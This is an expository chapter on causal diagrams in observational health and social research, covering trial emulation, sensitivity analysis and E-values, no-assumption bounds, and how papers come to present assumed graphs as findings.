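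An average ratio close to 1 between observational and trial results can hide large errors in both directions. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* examined 29 earlier reviews and found a median ratio of 0.92, but it classed 43.2% of the differences as extreme. A doctor who has one observational study and no trial cannot tell from the average whether that study is accurate.

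### What agreement says about the graph

Agreement between a database study and a trial supports only the assumptions that the study's estimate needed. Suppose the study adjusts for age and smoking. Its estimate doesn't depend on whether age affects smoking, so agreement with the trial provides no evidence about an arrow from age to smoking. The agreement does support the claim that no important back-door path stayed open, but this support is limited because the biases from two omitted confounders can cancel out.

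Besides its main outcomes, RCT-DUPLICATE examined 35 control outcomes for which the rough result could be predicted. Six did not come out as expected, and confounding or other biases may explain four of these. Yet for five of the six, the main estimate agreed strongly with the trial. An analysis can therefore match a trial on one outcome and apparently go wrong on another in the same patients.

Agreement also means little if the trial is imprecise. The database study of PRONOUNCE, a trial of prostate cancer drugs, met all three of the project's criteria for agreement. But the trial had stopped early, and its confidence interval (0.59 to 2.79) was so wide that almost any plausible estimate would have fallen inside it.

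Disagreement between a trial and a database study can also be hard to interpret. The EINSTEIN trials tested a blood thinner in patients with clots in the leg and in patients with clots in the lung. The trial ratios were 0.68 for leg clots and 1.12 for lung clots, while the database studies gave 0.75 and 0.67. The database estimate for lung clots clearly disagreed with its trial, but the two trials also differed considerably from each other. Chance in the lung trial may explain part of the disagreement.

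Researchers make such comparisons mainly to learn when to trust observational studies where no trial exists. The RCT-DUPLICATE team proposes using a known trial to correct the next study. Suppose a database study gives a ratio of 0.80 where the trial found 0.90, so its estimate is 0.80/0.90 = 0.89 times the trial's. If the same database gives 0.70 for a new group of patients, the corrected ratio is 0.70/0.89 = 0.79. The team's actual method also allows for uncertainty in the correction.

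This assumes that the bias is similar in both studies, which the team calls an "untestable assumption" in its slides. The assumption is easier to believe when the studies are similar. In one of the team's examples, both studies compare the same two drugs, first for clots after hip replacement and then for clots after knee replacement. In another, the first study covers surgical patients and the second covers people who have already had a clot, and the comparison drug also changes. Doctors may then choose between the drugs for different reasons, which would mean different arrows into the treatment.

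### Graphs from experts and from the literature

Researchers who have no trial or natural experiment usually base their arrows on expert judgement or earlier studies. Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, reviewed 234 articles in health research and found that the published graphs had 12 variables and 29 arrows on average. Twelve variables form 66 pairs, so a graph of that size also has 37 pairs with no arrow, and each of those omissions needs support as well.

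Few authors report the evidence for their arrows. Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, examined 72 graphs from four leading journals. The articles cited published evidence for the arrows in eleven graphs, said that evidence existed but cited none for another eleven, and gave no basis for the other fifty. They reported involving experts in eleven of the 72 graphs. Where an article gives no basis for the arrows, the researchers may still have had good reasons for them, but readers cannot check those reasons.

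Experts seem to agree most easily where the evidence is already clear, as with the sequence of events in a child's urinary infection. A graph about the long-term effects of COVID-19 was harder. *Consensus elements for observational research on COVID-19-related long-term outcomes* describes four expert groups that met online for two days, none of which finished its graph. A smaller group then held four more meetings, drafted a graph for deaths within 12 months of infection, and revised it until the wider group reached consensus. The four original groups may have run out of time, so their unfinished graphs don't show how much they disagreed.

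Agreement among many experts is weaker evidence if they all learned from the same studies. *DoWhy* (2021), a paper about a software library for causal analysis, adds that experts sometimes confuse correlation with causation, and that even specialists may not understand a system well enough to draw its causal graph. Asking experts to draw their graphs separately before they meet would at least record their disagreements, which show where more evidence is needed.

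*Reflection on modern methods* describes a workshop in which experts drew graphs for a complex intervention in English primary care. The organisers consider this approach especially useful for new treatments with little published evidence, and they want health service users and providers to contribute as well as researchers.

For questions with a larger literature, *Evidence synthesis for constructing directed acyclic graphs (ESC-DAGs)* proposes combining the methods of systematic reviews with principles of causal inference. A graph built this way can come with a record of the evidence for each arrow. For graph B, such a record would show that the arrow from HPV to cancer is much better supported than the omission of an arrow from chlamydia.

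A graph based on the literature can also repeat old mistakes. *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research*, a review of methods for building graphs, warns that earlier authors may have chosen their variables without any causal reasoning. If nine studies adjusted for a variable only because an earlier one did, their agreement adds no evidence. The review also finds that synthesising every study quickly becomes impractical on a well-researched topic. It suggests listing the common causes that similar studies used and then asking experts which ones belong in the graph.

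Language models are a newer source of judgements about arrows. *Causal Ensemble Agent* (2026) combines several discovery algorithms and uses a language model to weight them. For each pair of variables, the prompt includes a description of both, a profile of the data, and each algorithm's result on whether a direct link exists. The model then rates each algorithm's reliability for that pair from 0 to 10, taking into account whether a third variable might explain the link. The descriptions let it use knowledge from outside the data set, but that knowledge comes largely from the same literature, including its errors. Testing such judgements properly would require systems whose true graphs are known to the researchers but absent from the model's training data.

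## What follows if the graph is partly wrong

A graph based on expert judgement or earlier studies will often contain a mistake, but some conclusions drawn from it may still be right. Pearl made this point to Igor Mandel, the reader who had asked about calories. If the true model differs from the assumed one, graphical methods can show which causal questions the investigator will still answer correctly.

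### Effects that survive an error

Suppose a company assigns hours of training by lottery and wants to know how training affects pay. Its analyst assumes the first graph below, but the second is true because ambitious employees learn more and bargain harder.

```
Assumed graph:

training ──→ skill ────→ pay
   │                      ↑
   └──────────────────────┘

True graph:

               ┌ ambition ┐
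               ↓          ↓
training ──→ skill ────→ pay
   │                      ↑
   └──────────────────────┘
```

Suppose all effects are linear and every variable has a variance of 1. Training affects skill with a coefficient of 0.6, skill affects pay with a coefficient of 0.5, and training affects pay directly with a coefficient of 0.1. The total effect of training on pay is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4. Ambition adds 0.16 to the correlation between skill and pay, bringing it to 0.72.

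The analyst gets the total effect right. Under either graph it equals the correlation between training and pay, 0.4, because the lottery leaves no back-door path from training. To find the direct effect, she holds skill fixed, as her graph allows:

(0.4 − 0.6 × 0.72) / (1 − 0.6²) = −0.05

The true figure is 0.1. She wrongly concludes that training slightly lowers pay, apart from its effect through skill. This is the same error as holding mastery of the syllabus fixed in the tutoring trial. Her data on the three variables cannot reveal the mistake, because the assumed graph links every pair of them.

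The example adapts one by Pearl, in *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals*. The same paper takes up a problem that the sociologist Otis Duncan had set in a 1975 textbook: which estimates from a wrong diagram are also correct for the true one? Pearl's method is to list the sets of variables that are valid for adjustment in each graph and look for a match. He compares four graphs that contain two possible confounders, Z₁ and Z₂:

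| True graph | Adjusting for Z₂ only | Adjusting for both |
|---|---|---|
| Graph 1 | correct | correct |
| Graph 2 | biased | correct |
| Graph 3 | biased | correct |
| Graph 4 | biased | biased |

An investigator who believes graph 1 could use either adjustment. Adjusting for both is safer, because the answer will also be right if graph 2 or graph 3 is true.

Mandel objected, correctly, that the method compares only graphs that somebody has thought of. If water, carbohydrates and fibre each have an arrow to calories and no other links, every combination of them passes Pearl's test, so the test does not show that fat and protein are missing.

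### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Sometimes an investigator suspects a missing confounder but cannot name or measure it. When studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both, the hypothesis in Pearl's tar example. Nobody could rule out such a gene. In *Smoking and lung cancer*, first published in 1959, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues (2009) instead considered how common a hidden factor would have to be among smokers to explain the link.

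Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. Suppose that smoking is harmless and a gene explains the whole difference. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who carry the gene, p₀ the share of non-smokers who do, r the risk for people without it, and d the extra risk for carriers. The risk ratio, which is the risk among smokers divided by the risk among non-smokers, is then

(r + p₁d) / (r + p₀d)

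If only carriers get lung cancer, r is zero and the ratio equals p₁/p₀. A larger r adds the same amount to the top and the bottom, which brings the ratio closer to 1. The gene must therefore be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

Even that may not be enough. If 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers carry the gene, and carriers have 20 times the risk of other people, the risk ratio is only 6.2. If more than one non-smoker in nine carries the gene, it cannot explain the association, because more than 100% of smokers would have to carry it. For heavy smokers the risk ratio was about 60, so the gene could explain their risk only if at most one non-smoker in 60 carried it.

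Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, point out three restrictions in the original argument. It considers a single factor that people either have or lack, it assumes that this factor and smoking do not modify each other's effects, and it asks only whether the factor explains the association completely. Their own result needs none of these. Let a be the number of times more common the hidden factor is among exposed people than among unexposed people. Let b be the number of times it multiplies the risk of disease. If the factor has several levels, a and b are the largest such ratios. Confounding can then inflate the risk ratio by at most

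ab / (a + b − 1)

In one large study, men who smoked had 10.73 times the lung cancer risk of other men. A hidden factor with a and b both equal to 10.73 could inflate this ratio by a factor of at most 5.63, so smoking would still multiply the risk by at least 10.73/5.63 = 1.91.

*The impossible confounder*, which applies the same kind of reasoning to COVID-19 vaccines, requires only that the product of the two ratios be at least as large as the observed risk ratio, which is a much weaker condition. By that test, a factor with a = 3 and b = 3 might explain a ninefold risk, but Ding and VanderWeele's formula shows that it could explain a ratio of at most 9/5 = 1.8. The weaker condition is true, but it makes confounding look like a more plausible explanation than it is.

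### The E-value

Since a and b can trade off against each other, many pairs could explain the same association. For a ninefold risk, the smallest sufficient values are:

| Times as common among smokers (a) | Times it must multiply the risk (b) |
|---|---|
| 9 | no finite number is enough |
| 10 | 81 |
| 12 | 33 |
| 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 33 | 12 |

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed reporting the point at which the two are equal and called it the E-value. Setting a = b = E and the maximum inflation equal to the observed risk ratio RR gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR. The solution is

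E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 2, the E-value is 2 + √2 ≈ 3.4. For a ratio of 9, it is 9 + √72 ≈ 17.5. If the ratio is below 1, the analyst first inverts it, so a treatment that halves a risk also has an E-value of 3.4. VanderWeele and Ding recommend a second E-value for the confidence limit nearest to 1.

An E-value of 3.4 means that a confounder of that strength could explain the association, not that it would. Nor does it show whether such a confounder exists or is unlikely to exist. *Causality or confounding?* describes a review which found that women taking antidepressants had 1.41 times the usual risk of miscarriage. The E-value is 2.17, and the reviewers concluded that alcohol could explain the result, because its links with antidepressant use and with miscarriage are both stronger than that. But suppose 10% of the women on antidepressants drink heavily, compared with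 4% of other women, and heavy drinking multiplies the risk of miscarriage by 2.5. Both ratios are 2.5, yet drinking would produce a risk ratio of only about 1.08, because few women in either group drink heavily.

Several modest confounders can also together produce an association larger than any of them could produce alone. Suppose three independent factors each double a risk. If all exposed people have all three, and half of unexposed people have each one, the factors produce a risk ratio of (2/1.5)³ ≈ 2.4. Each factor has a = b = 2, well below the 3.4 that a single confounder would need to explain a ratio of 2.

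Freedman's cancer table shows how an E-value can reassure an investigator who has overlooked a real confounder. After adjustment for herpes, the cancer rate is 186 with chlamydia and 91 without it, so the risk ratio is 2.04 and the E-value is 3.5. An epidemiologist who had never heard of HPV might doubt that any unknown factor was so strongly associated with both chlamydia and cancer. But HPV causes almost all cervical cancer, so b is enormous, and a needs to be only slightly above 2.04 to explain away the association. HPV spreads through sex, so it could easily be that much more common among women with another sexually transmitted infection.

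The E-value also does not account for measurement error, participant selection or selective reporting, as VanderWeele and Ding acknowledge. They add that a small E-value is not evidence that an effect is absent. The same E-value is more reassuring in a study that has adjusted for income, education and occupation than in one that has adjusted for education alone, because the hidden confounder would have to act independently of all three.

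*Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* questions whether the E-value adds anything to the effect estimate, since the two rise together almost in a straight line. For risk ratios of 2 or more, subtracting 0.5 from twice the ratio gives the E-value to within 0.1, so anyone who knows the ratio can work it out without learning more about the study. The paper also notes that no general rule can determine which E-values are small enough to cause concern, and that calculating them automatically may give researchers an excuse not to think seriously about confounding.

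The objection about information is correct, but the conversion may still help readers who would otherwise rely on p-values. VanderWeele and Ding compare two findings about breastfeeding, which was associated with less childhood leukaemia (ratio 0.80, p < 0.001) and less ovarian cancer in mothers (ratio 0.5, p = 0.006). The leukaemia association is less likely to be due to chance, but a weaker confounder could explain it, because its E-value is 1.8, compared with 3.4 for ovarian cancer.

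Some evidence supports the worry about automatic use. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, found 87 papers that had reported 516 E-values by the end of 2018. Only 14 of the papers concluded that remaining confounding probably threatened any of their main conclusions. The other 73 may have been right not to conclude this, but their E-values alone could not establish that they were.

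### Dropping the assumption and reporting a range

An investigator can also make no assumption about confounding and report every value of the effect that the data allow. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach. Suppose that 1,000 unemployed people can choose whether to take a course:

| | People | Found a job | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the course | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Did not take it | 600 | 240 | 40% |

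If everyone had taken the course, the 240 successes among the 400 who did take it would be unchanged. Nobody knows how the other 600 would have fared. At worst none would have found a job, and at best all would have, so the overall rate would lie between 24% and 84%. If nobody had taken the course, the 240 successes among the 600 would be unchanged and the fate of the other 400 unknown, which gives a rate between 24% and 64%. The effect of the course on the job rate therefore lies between

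24 − 64 = −40 percentage points and 84 − 24 = +60 percentage points

Before seeing any data, the investigator knew only that the effect was between −100 and +100 points. The data halved that range without any assumption about why people chose the course. The narrower range still depends on accurate records and on one person's choice not affecting another's job prospects.

These no-assumption bounds are always 100 points apart for a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, and they always include zero. They can never show that a treatment works. To narrow them, the investigator has to add assumptions, but she can add them one at a time and see what each contributes:

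| Assumption | Range of the effect, in points |
|---|---|
| None | −40 to +60 |
| The course never costs anyone a job | 0 to +60 |
| Those who took it had prospects at least as good as the others' | −40 to +20 |
| Both | 0 to +20 |

Someone who rejects an assumption can see the range without it. Reporting only a single estimate of 20 points, which depends on the two groups having had equal prospects, would hide this choice.

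Sensitivity analysis falls between reporting the full range of possible effects and reporting a single estimate. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) presents it as an extension of bounds. In the course example, suppose that the 600 people who did not take the course would have had k times the success rate of the 400 who did, both if everyone had taken it and if no one had. If k = 1, the groups are comparable and the effect is 20 points. If k = 2/3, then 40% of the 600 would have found jobs with the course, and 60% of the 400 without it. The overall rate is then 48% with or without the course, so the effect is zero. The course therefore helps if k is above two thirds. A record of how both groups had fared in earlier spells of unemployment could give some idea of whether it is.

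### Several graphs at once

An investigator who doubts more than one arrow can calculate the effect under each graph she considers possible. In Freedman's table, three graphs give these figures for the extra cancers per 100,000 if all women had chlamydia instead of none:

| Graph | Adjustment | Extra cases |
|---|---|---|
| Graph A: sexual contact leads to both infections, and both cause cancer | for herpes | 95 |
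| Graph D: chlamydia makes herpes more likely, and both cause cancer | none | 100 |
| Graph B: both infections are only markers for HPV | not needed | 0 |

Graphs A and D show different relationships between the infections but give almost the same answer, while graph B gives a very different one. An investigator with money for one more study should therefore test for HPV rather than study whether chlamydia leads to herpes.

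She could also average the three figures. If she gives graphs A and D a probability of 10% each and graph B 80%, the average is 0.1 × 95 + 0.1 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 19.5 extra cases. This is misleading as a description of what chlamydia does, because none of the graphs implies a figure near 20.

An average across the graphs can be more useful for a decision. Eliminating chlamydia would lower the overall cancer rate from 100 to about 91 under graph A and 90 under graph D, and would not change it under graph B. Suppose a health minister would pay for such a programme if she expected it to prevent at least three cases per 100,000 women a year. She should then pay if she judges that graphs A and D together have a probability of about one third or more, which she can do without giving each graph an exact weight.

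Even this judgement has to come from outside the table. If Freedman's table is equally probable under all three graphs, it doesn't change their relative weights, just as testing a million pupils could not favour the chain over the fork. Laboratory work on HPV can change the weights because the graphs imply different results for it.

Equal weights are not neutral either, because they depend on how the investigator divides up the graphs. With three graphs, each gets one third. If she splits graph B into two versions, one in which sexual contact affects herpes directly and one in which it does so through a further variable, the two versions together get half the weight, even though nothing about chlamydia has changed. If she has never heard of HPV, she will not list graph B at all, so its weight will be zero.

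### What investigators still have to assume

Ding and VanderWeele explain that the words "without assumptions" in their title apply to only some statements. They can prove how strong a hidden confounder must be to explain an association. To conclude that the association is at least partly causal, someone still has to argue that no hidden confounder is that strong. This assumption replaces the stronger one that there is no confounder at all.

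This is easier to defend when a confounder would have to be strong to explain the result. For smoking, it means ruling out a factor at least nine times as common among smokers, so many weaker confounders could still exist. For small effects, it is hardly easier. *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists and advanced liver outcomes in type 2 diabetes*, a review of a class of diabetes drugs, found a ratio of 0.85, with an E-value of 1.63 for the estimate and about 1.16 for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. Ruling out every confounder above 1.16 is almost as hard as ruling out all confounding. The review warns against treating the E-value as evidence of causality.

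Other researchers draw bolder conclusions from similar numbers. *Association between the serum uric acid-to-creatinine ratio index*, a study of a blood measure and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, reports E-values of 1.73 and 1.46 and calls the association "moderately robust". That seems generous, given that VanderWeele and Ding thought a confounder with ratios of 1.4 was not implausible in the leukaemia example. It would be better, they suggest, to compare the E-value with the same ratios calculated for each confounder the study did measure. If the ratios for age or body weight reach 1.7, those for an unmeasured factor might too.

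In *Statistical methods*, Greenland (2025) recommends treating statistical inferences in general as speculations, because the data under analysis cannot fully check the assumptions behind them. Greenland thinks that an inaccurate model can still give useful hints about reality, and that comparing results from several methods partly addresses the dependence on any one of them. The chapter cites studies in which several well-qualified research teams analyzed the same data and got results that varied greatly and sometimes conflicted. A range calculated by one team may therefore be too narrow, even if the team varied every assumption it thought of.

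Greenland (2021), in *The causal foundations of applied probability and statistics*, argues that only physically blocking every influence on treatment or selection can justify by deduction all the assumptions behind a missing arrow. A sensitivity analysis does not block any of these influences. In the course example, it shows that the programme helps if k is above two thirds, but someone has to guess k. Randomising places by lottery would make that guess unnecessary.

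## How assumed graphs come to be read as findings

An analyst who works out that a training course helps if k is above two thirds knows that k is a guess. Someone who reads in a newspaper that the course helps does not. The condition can get lost at any step between the first sketch of a graph and the headline, even if nobody along the way writes anything they know to be false. These are the errors to look for:

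| Step | Error |
|---|---|
| Drawing | Adding an arrow because two variables are correlated |
| Drawing | Leaving out arrows without giving a reason |
| Checking | Treating a good fit as confirmation |
| Deriving | Treating an identified effect as an established one |
| Estimating | Presenting a coefficient as evidence for the graph that gave it its meaning |
| Reading | Taking the diagram for a result |
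| Reading | Dropping the "if" between the methods section and the headline |

### Schooling and jobs in Scotland

Wright's path diagrams became popular in sociology after 1967, when Peter Blau and Otis Duncan published one about education and social standing. In *As Others See Us*, Freedman (1987) examined a later such model, from a 1984 book in which Keith Hope compared Scotland with the United States. The Scottish data came from a survey that followed nearly 600 boys from 1947, when they were 11, until 1964. In Hope's graph, a boy's IQ and his father's occupation affect his education, and all three affect the job he eventually gets.

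Hope estimated that education had a direct effect on occupation of about 0.47 in both Scotland and the United States, measured in standard deviations. Part of education's influence came from passing on advantages that boys already had. In Scotland, the part that passed on IQ was more than four times as large as the part that passed on the father's occupation, while in the United States it was only twice as large. Hope concluded that Scotland was the more meritocratic country, and introduced this conclusion with the words "What we have shown".

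Freedman searched Hope's book for reasons to believe the graph and found only a few sentences. In them, Hope wrote that boys bring "cleverness, character, and class" to the social system, and that the model left out character because comparable data were lacking. The graph therefore omitted a cause that Hope had named. When Hope included personality and qualifications in an earlier article, the estimated direct effect of education was 0.23, about half the estimate in the book.

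Freedman used this drop to show how sensitive the result was to the choice of variables, but it does not prove that 0.47 was wrong. Boys gain qualifications at school, so qualifications are probably a mediator, and holding them fixed removes part of education's effect. Personality is more likely to be a confounder, and leaving it out would make 0.47 too high. The data do not show which arrows are correct, so we cannot tell from them how much of the drop corrects an error and how much comes from estimating a different effect.

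The measure of education was also doubtful. It ranked boys by the type of course they took, but the top category differed from the third only in whether the boy had finished the course, which depends partly on his ability and character. Freedman asked readers to suppose that the scale was really a second IQ test. The calculation would still produce an "effect of education", but that number would contain no information about schools.

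In Freedman's words, a path model's assumptions "are inputs to the statistical analysis rather than outputs". He accepted one conclusion that does not depend on assumptions about what causes what, namely that neither country was a caste society. In both countries, about 70% of the variation in occupation remained among boys with the same IQ, education and father's occupation.

### Errors in drawing the graph

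Freedman's paper also gives an invented example of an arrow based on a correlation. A large survey finds that each extra year of schooling goes with 5% more income, and the data scatter around the fitted line as in a textbook example. An analyst draws an arrow from education to income and concludes that another year at school would raise people's incomes by 5%. But family background influences both, so the true effect may be smaller. If the analyst adds family background to the graph, a critic can raise the same objection about age, sex or ability.

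Correlation is an equally poor guide to which variables to adjust for. Reinhammar and Waernbaum (2025), in *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, reviewed 66 observational studies of risk factors from the *Lancet*, *BMJ* and *JAMA* families of journals. Thirteen used stepwise selection, in which a program adds or drops variables according to a statistical criterion. Eleven, including six of those thirteen, first discarded every variable without a significant association of its own. Neither procedure can distinguish a confounder from a collider, because both kinds of variable are correlated with the treatment and the outcome. In the tutoring trial, both procedures would probably have kept mastery of the syllabus, and adjusting for it made helpful tutoring look harmful.

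Researchers also leave out arrows without explanation. In the 144 published graphs that Tennant and colleagues could examine, the median graph included 46% of the possible arrows, and only four graphs included all of them. The reviewers suggest that researchers are reluctant to declare a causal relationship without strong evidence. If so, their caution leads them to make a stronger claim, because omitting an arrow assumes more than drawing one. Researchers probably also omit arrows because graphs with many of them are hard to read.

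A coefficient of zero is not enough reason to leave out an arrow either. Suppose X is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and Y always equals X². As Freedman pointed out, the best straight line through these data is flat, although X completely determines Y.

Hidden causes are easy to omit because there are no data on them. *Directed acyclic graphs in perioperative observational research* (Watson, Hickman and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 19 studies of surgery and the care around it. Seven mentioned unmeasured variables in the text but left them out of the graph, and six did not mention any. Only three drew them and discussed what they meant for the results. A reader who looks only at the graph in one of the seven would think the researchers had measured everything that mattered.

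### How often papers justify their graphs

Several reviews have counted how many health papers show a causal graph and support it. The reviews chose their papers in different ways, so their percentages are not directly comparable. *Gaps in the usage and reporting of multiple imputation for incomplete data* is mainly about missing data, but it also recorded whether each of 130 observational studies with causal questions had presented a graph.

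| Review | Papers | Showed a graph | Support for the arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennant and colleagues | 234 that reported using graphs, 1999–2017 | 62% | 8 of 144 graphs came with a citation for at least one arrow |
| Deng and Du | 66 from leading medical journals | all, by selection | 11 of 72 graphs came with published evidence |
| Watson and colleagues | 19 on surgical care | all, by selection | none documented a structured literature search |
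| *Gaps in the usage and reporting* | 130 with causal questions | 31% | not examined |
| Reinhammar and Waernbaum | 66 on risk factors | 3 papers | not examined |

The share of graphs with cited evidence is higher in Deng and Du's review (15%) than in Tennant and colleagues' (6%). Practice may have improved, but Deng and Du looked only at prestigious journals, which may also explain the difference.

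Tests against data were even rarer than citations. None of the 234 articles in Tennant and colleagues' review reported checking whether its graph was compatible with its data. Many of these graphs had dozens of missing arrows, so they probably implied testable independences. The reviewers suspect that some researchers did not know such tests exist, and that others worried about changing a graph to suit the data.

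Even a well-supported graph helps a reader only if the analysis follows it. Deng and Du found that for 39 of the 72 graphs, the researchers did not make the adjustments the graph called for. In 19 cases they did not adjust for every confounder in the graph, usually because they lacked the data. In 23 they adjusted for something the graph did not call for, and in seven of those the extra variables were not in the graph at all. A reader who checked such a graph would be checking the assumptions of a different analysis from the one reported. Deng and Du did not examine how much the mismatches changed the results.

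### Errors in checking, deriving and estimating

Hope's graph was complete, meaning that every pair of its four variables was connected. The model therefore had six numbers to estimate and could reproduce the six correlations between the variables exactly, whatever the data. Even a graph with missing arrows usually has equivalent graphs that fit the data equally well.

Freedman contrasted such models with one used by the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. In 1801 astronomers lost sight of the asteroid Ceres when it passed too close to the sun. Gauss used Newton's laws and the earlier sightings to calculate where it would reappear, and astronomers found it there. Gauss also assumed a model, but Newton's laws had strong support, and the prediction could have failed.

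Readers can easily mistake an "identified" effect for an "established" one because the technical vocabulary sounds like approval. DAGitty is an open-source program that takes a graph and returns a "minimally sufficient adjustment set", meaning a set of variables that blocks every back-door path and would no longer do so if any variable were removed. The set is sufficient if the graph is right. Given graph A from the cancer example, the program would report that adjusting for herpes is enough to estimate the effect of chlamydia. It cannot account for HPV, which graph A omits. Krieger and Davey Smith observe that many papers now contain some version of "we used the software DAGitty to find a minimally sufficient adjustment set". The sentence describes a correct calculation, but a reader may take it to mean that a computer has checked the study for confounding.

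Krieger and Davey Smith also describe a study of how a high body mass index leads to heart disease. Its graph included C-reactive protein (CRP), a blood marker of inflammation, as a mediator, and the study concluded that CRP accounted for 6–8% of the effect. But a large body of other evidence indicates that CRP does not cause heart disease, so the graph's arrow from CRP to heart disease is probably wrong. Atherosclerosis, the build-up of deposits in the arteries, involves inflammation, causes heart disease and may also raise CRP.

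A small calculation shows how a figure of this size can arise without the arrow. Suppose the true graph is

```
                                     ┌──→ CRP
body mass index ──→ atherosclerosis ─┤
                                     └──→ heart disease
```

Let all effects be linear and every variable have a variance of 1. Body mass affects atherosclerosis with a coefficient of 0.5, and atherosclerosis affects CRP with a coefficient of 0.3 and heart disease with one of 0.4. The total effect of body mass on heart disease is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. By Wright's rule, CRP has a correlation of 0.15 with body mass and 0.12 with heart disease. If the analyst holds CRP fixed, the coefficient for body mass becomes

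(0.2 − 0.15 × 0.12) / (1 − 0.15²) ≈ 0.186

Adjusting for CRP reduces the association by 7%. An analyst whose graph has an arrow from CRP to heart disease would report that CRP mediates 7% of the effect, when in fact it mediates none. The association falls only because CRP is a rough measure of atherosclerosis, which the analyst has not recorded.

The 7% figure is the share carried by CRP only if the arrow from CRP to heart disease is real, so it cannot be evidence for that arrow. The number's precision makes the mistake of treating it as evidence harder to notice. According to Krieger and Davey Smith, a commentary praised the study for going "beyond vague causal effect estimation".

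### A missing arrow in a teaching example

A textbook example about education and diabetes shows how much can depend on one omission. Krieger and Davey Smith take it from a chapter by the epidemiologist Maria Glymour on causal graphs in social epidemiology. The question is whether a low level of education leads to diabetes later in life, and the graph represents the possibility that it does not:

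```
low family income ────────→ low education
       │
       ↓
mother's diabetes
       ↑
       │
mother's genetic risk ────→ diabetes
```

Suppose that researchers know whether each person's mother had diabetes but have no data on family income or genetic risk. The chapter advises them not to adjust for the mother's diabetes, because it is a collider in this graph. The only path between low education and the person's own diabetes runs through it, and that path is blocked unless they adjust for it. A traditional analyst would probably adjust for the mother's diabetes because it is associated with both education and diabetes.

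Krieger and Davey Smith object that the graph leaves out a plausible arrow. High blood sugar during pregnancy may affect the development of the child's brain, and so how far the child gets at school. With an arrow from the mother's diabetes to low education, there is a new back-door path:

low education ← mother's diabetes ← mother's genetic risk → diabetes

This path is open unless the researchers adjust for the mother's diabetes. Krieger and Davey Smith call this classical confounding and conclude that not adjusting could cause substantial bias. They cite evidence for the extra arrow and note that the chapter does not mention the possibility.

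They are right that the advice depends on the missing arrow, but adding it does not simply reverse the advice. The mother's diabetes is still a collider between family income and genetic risk, so adjusting for it closes one path and opens another. Some invented coefficients show the result. Let low income affect low education by 0.5 and the mother's diabetes by 0.2. Let genetic risk affect the mother's diabetes and the child's later diabetes by 0.5 each, and let the extra arrow have a coefficient of 0.3. The true effect of education on diabetes is zero throughout. Researchers would estimate it as follows:

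| True graph | No adjustment | Adjusting for mother's diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| As in the chapter | 0 | −0.025 |
| With the extra arrow | 0.075 | −0.030 |

With these figures, adjusting is safer because it is never far wrong. But the graphs alone do not show which error is larger. If low income affected the mother's diabetes by 0.5, adjusting under the second graph would give −0.09, which is further from the truth than 0.075.

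The two graphs do show what to measure. Adjusting for the mother's genetic risk gives the right answer under both, and so does adjusting for family income and the mother's diabetes together. A researcher who draws the doubtful arrow before collecting data can plan to record the variables for one of these adjustments, which would seem unnecessary if the arrow were omitted.

A researcher could not detect the mistake from the data on education and the two cases of diabetes. If the extra arrow exists and she follows the chapter's advice, she will find an association of 0.075 between low education and diabetes. She will take this to be an effect of education, because the assumed graph has no open back-door path.

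The chapter was meant to teach a rule about colliders, and the rule is correct. Its advice not to adjust for the mother's diabetes follows from the graph shown. Readers go wrong when they remember the advice as a fact about diabetes research and forget the graph it came from.

### From the methods section to the headline

The figure of 95 extra cancers per 100,000 from Freedman's table can show how a condition disappears. An imaginary paper about chlamydia might contain these sentences, in this order:

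1. *Methods:* "If herpes accounts for all confounding, adjusting for it identifies the effect of chlamydia."
2. *Results:* "After adjustment for herpes, chlamydia was associated with 95 additional cases per 100,000."
3. *Discussion:* "Eliminating chlamydia could therefore reduce the rate from 100 to 91."
4. *Newspaper:* "Wiping out chlamydia would prevent one in eleven cervical cancers."

The second sentence describes only an association, so it is true whichever graph is correct. The third interprets that association as an effect, which requires the assumption in the first sentence, but does not repeat the assumption. The fourth also omits the word "could". If graph B is correct, eliminating chlamydia would prevent no cancers.

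Researchers make the same move from association to intervention in published papers. Reinhammar and Waernbaum looked at how authors use the term "risk factor", which can mean either a cause of a disease or only something associated with it. One study called planned caesarean section a risk factor for a breathing problem in newborns and stated that the number of affected babies would inevitably rise as such operations became more common. That follows only if the operation causes the problem. Another study found no significant association between drugs for multiple sclerosis and severe COVID-19, and concluded that this strengthened the advice to keep taking the drugs. Neither sentence contains the word "cause", but the prediction and the advice both depend on a causal claim.

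Journal rules may encourage this. *JAMA* allows causal language only for randomised trials, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* does not allow it in observational studies. These rules are meant to prevent overstatement, but an author who may not write "effect" also has no natural place to write "this is the effect if the following graph is right". In *Gaps in the usage and reporting of multiple imputation for incomplete data*, 82% of the 130 studies identified variables to control for confounding, which makes sense only if the aim is causal, but only 25% stated that aim. More than half of those studies came from two epidemiology journals, whose authors one would expect to be unusually careful about causal questions.

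Readers who do see a graph may still mistake an assumption for a finding, because a graph drawn before an analysis can look like one produced by it. As *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research* explains, researchers usually treat a causal graph as an input that guides their estimates. The network diagrams now popular in psychology are the output of a statistical analysis, and so are the graphs that discovery algorithms return. In a path diagram like Hope's, the arrows are assumptions and the numbers on them are estimates from data, and printing them together makes both look like results.

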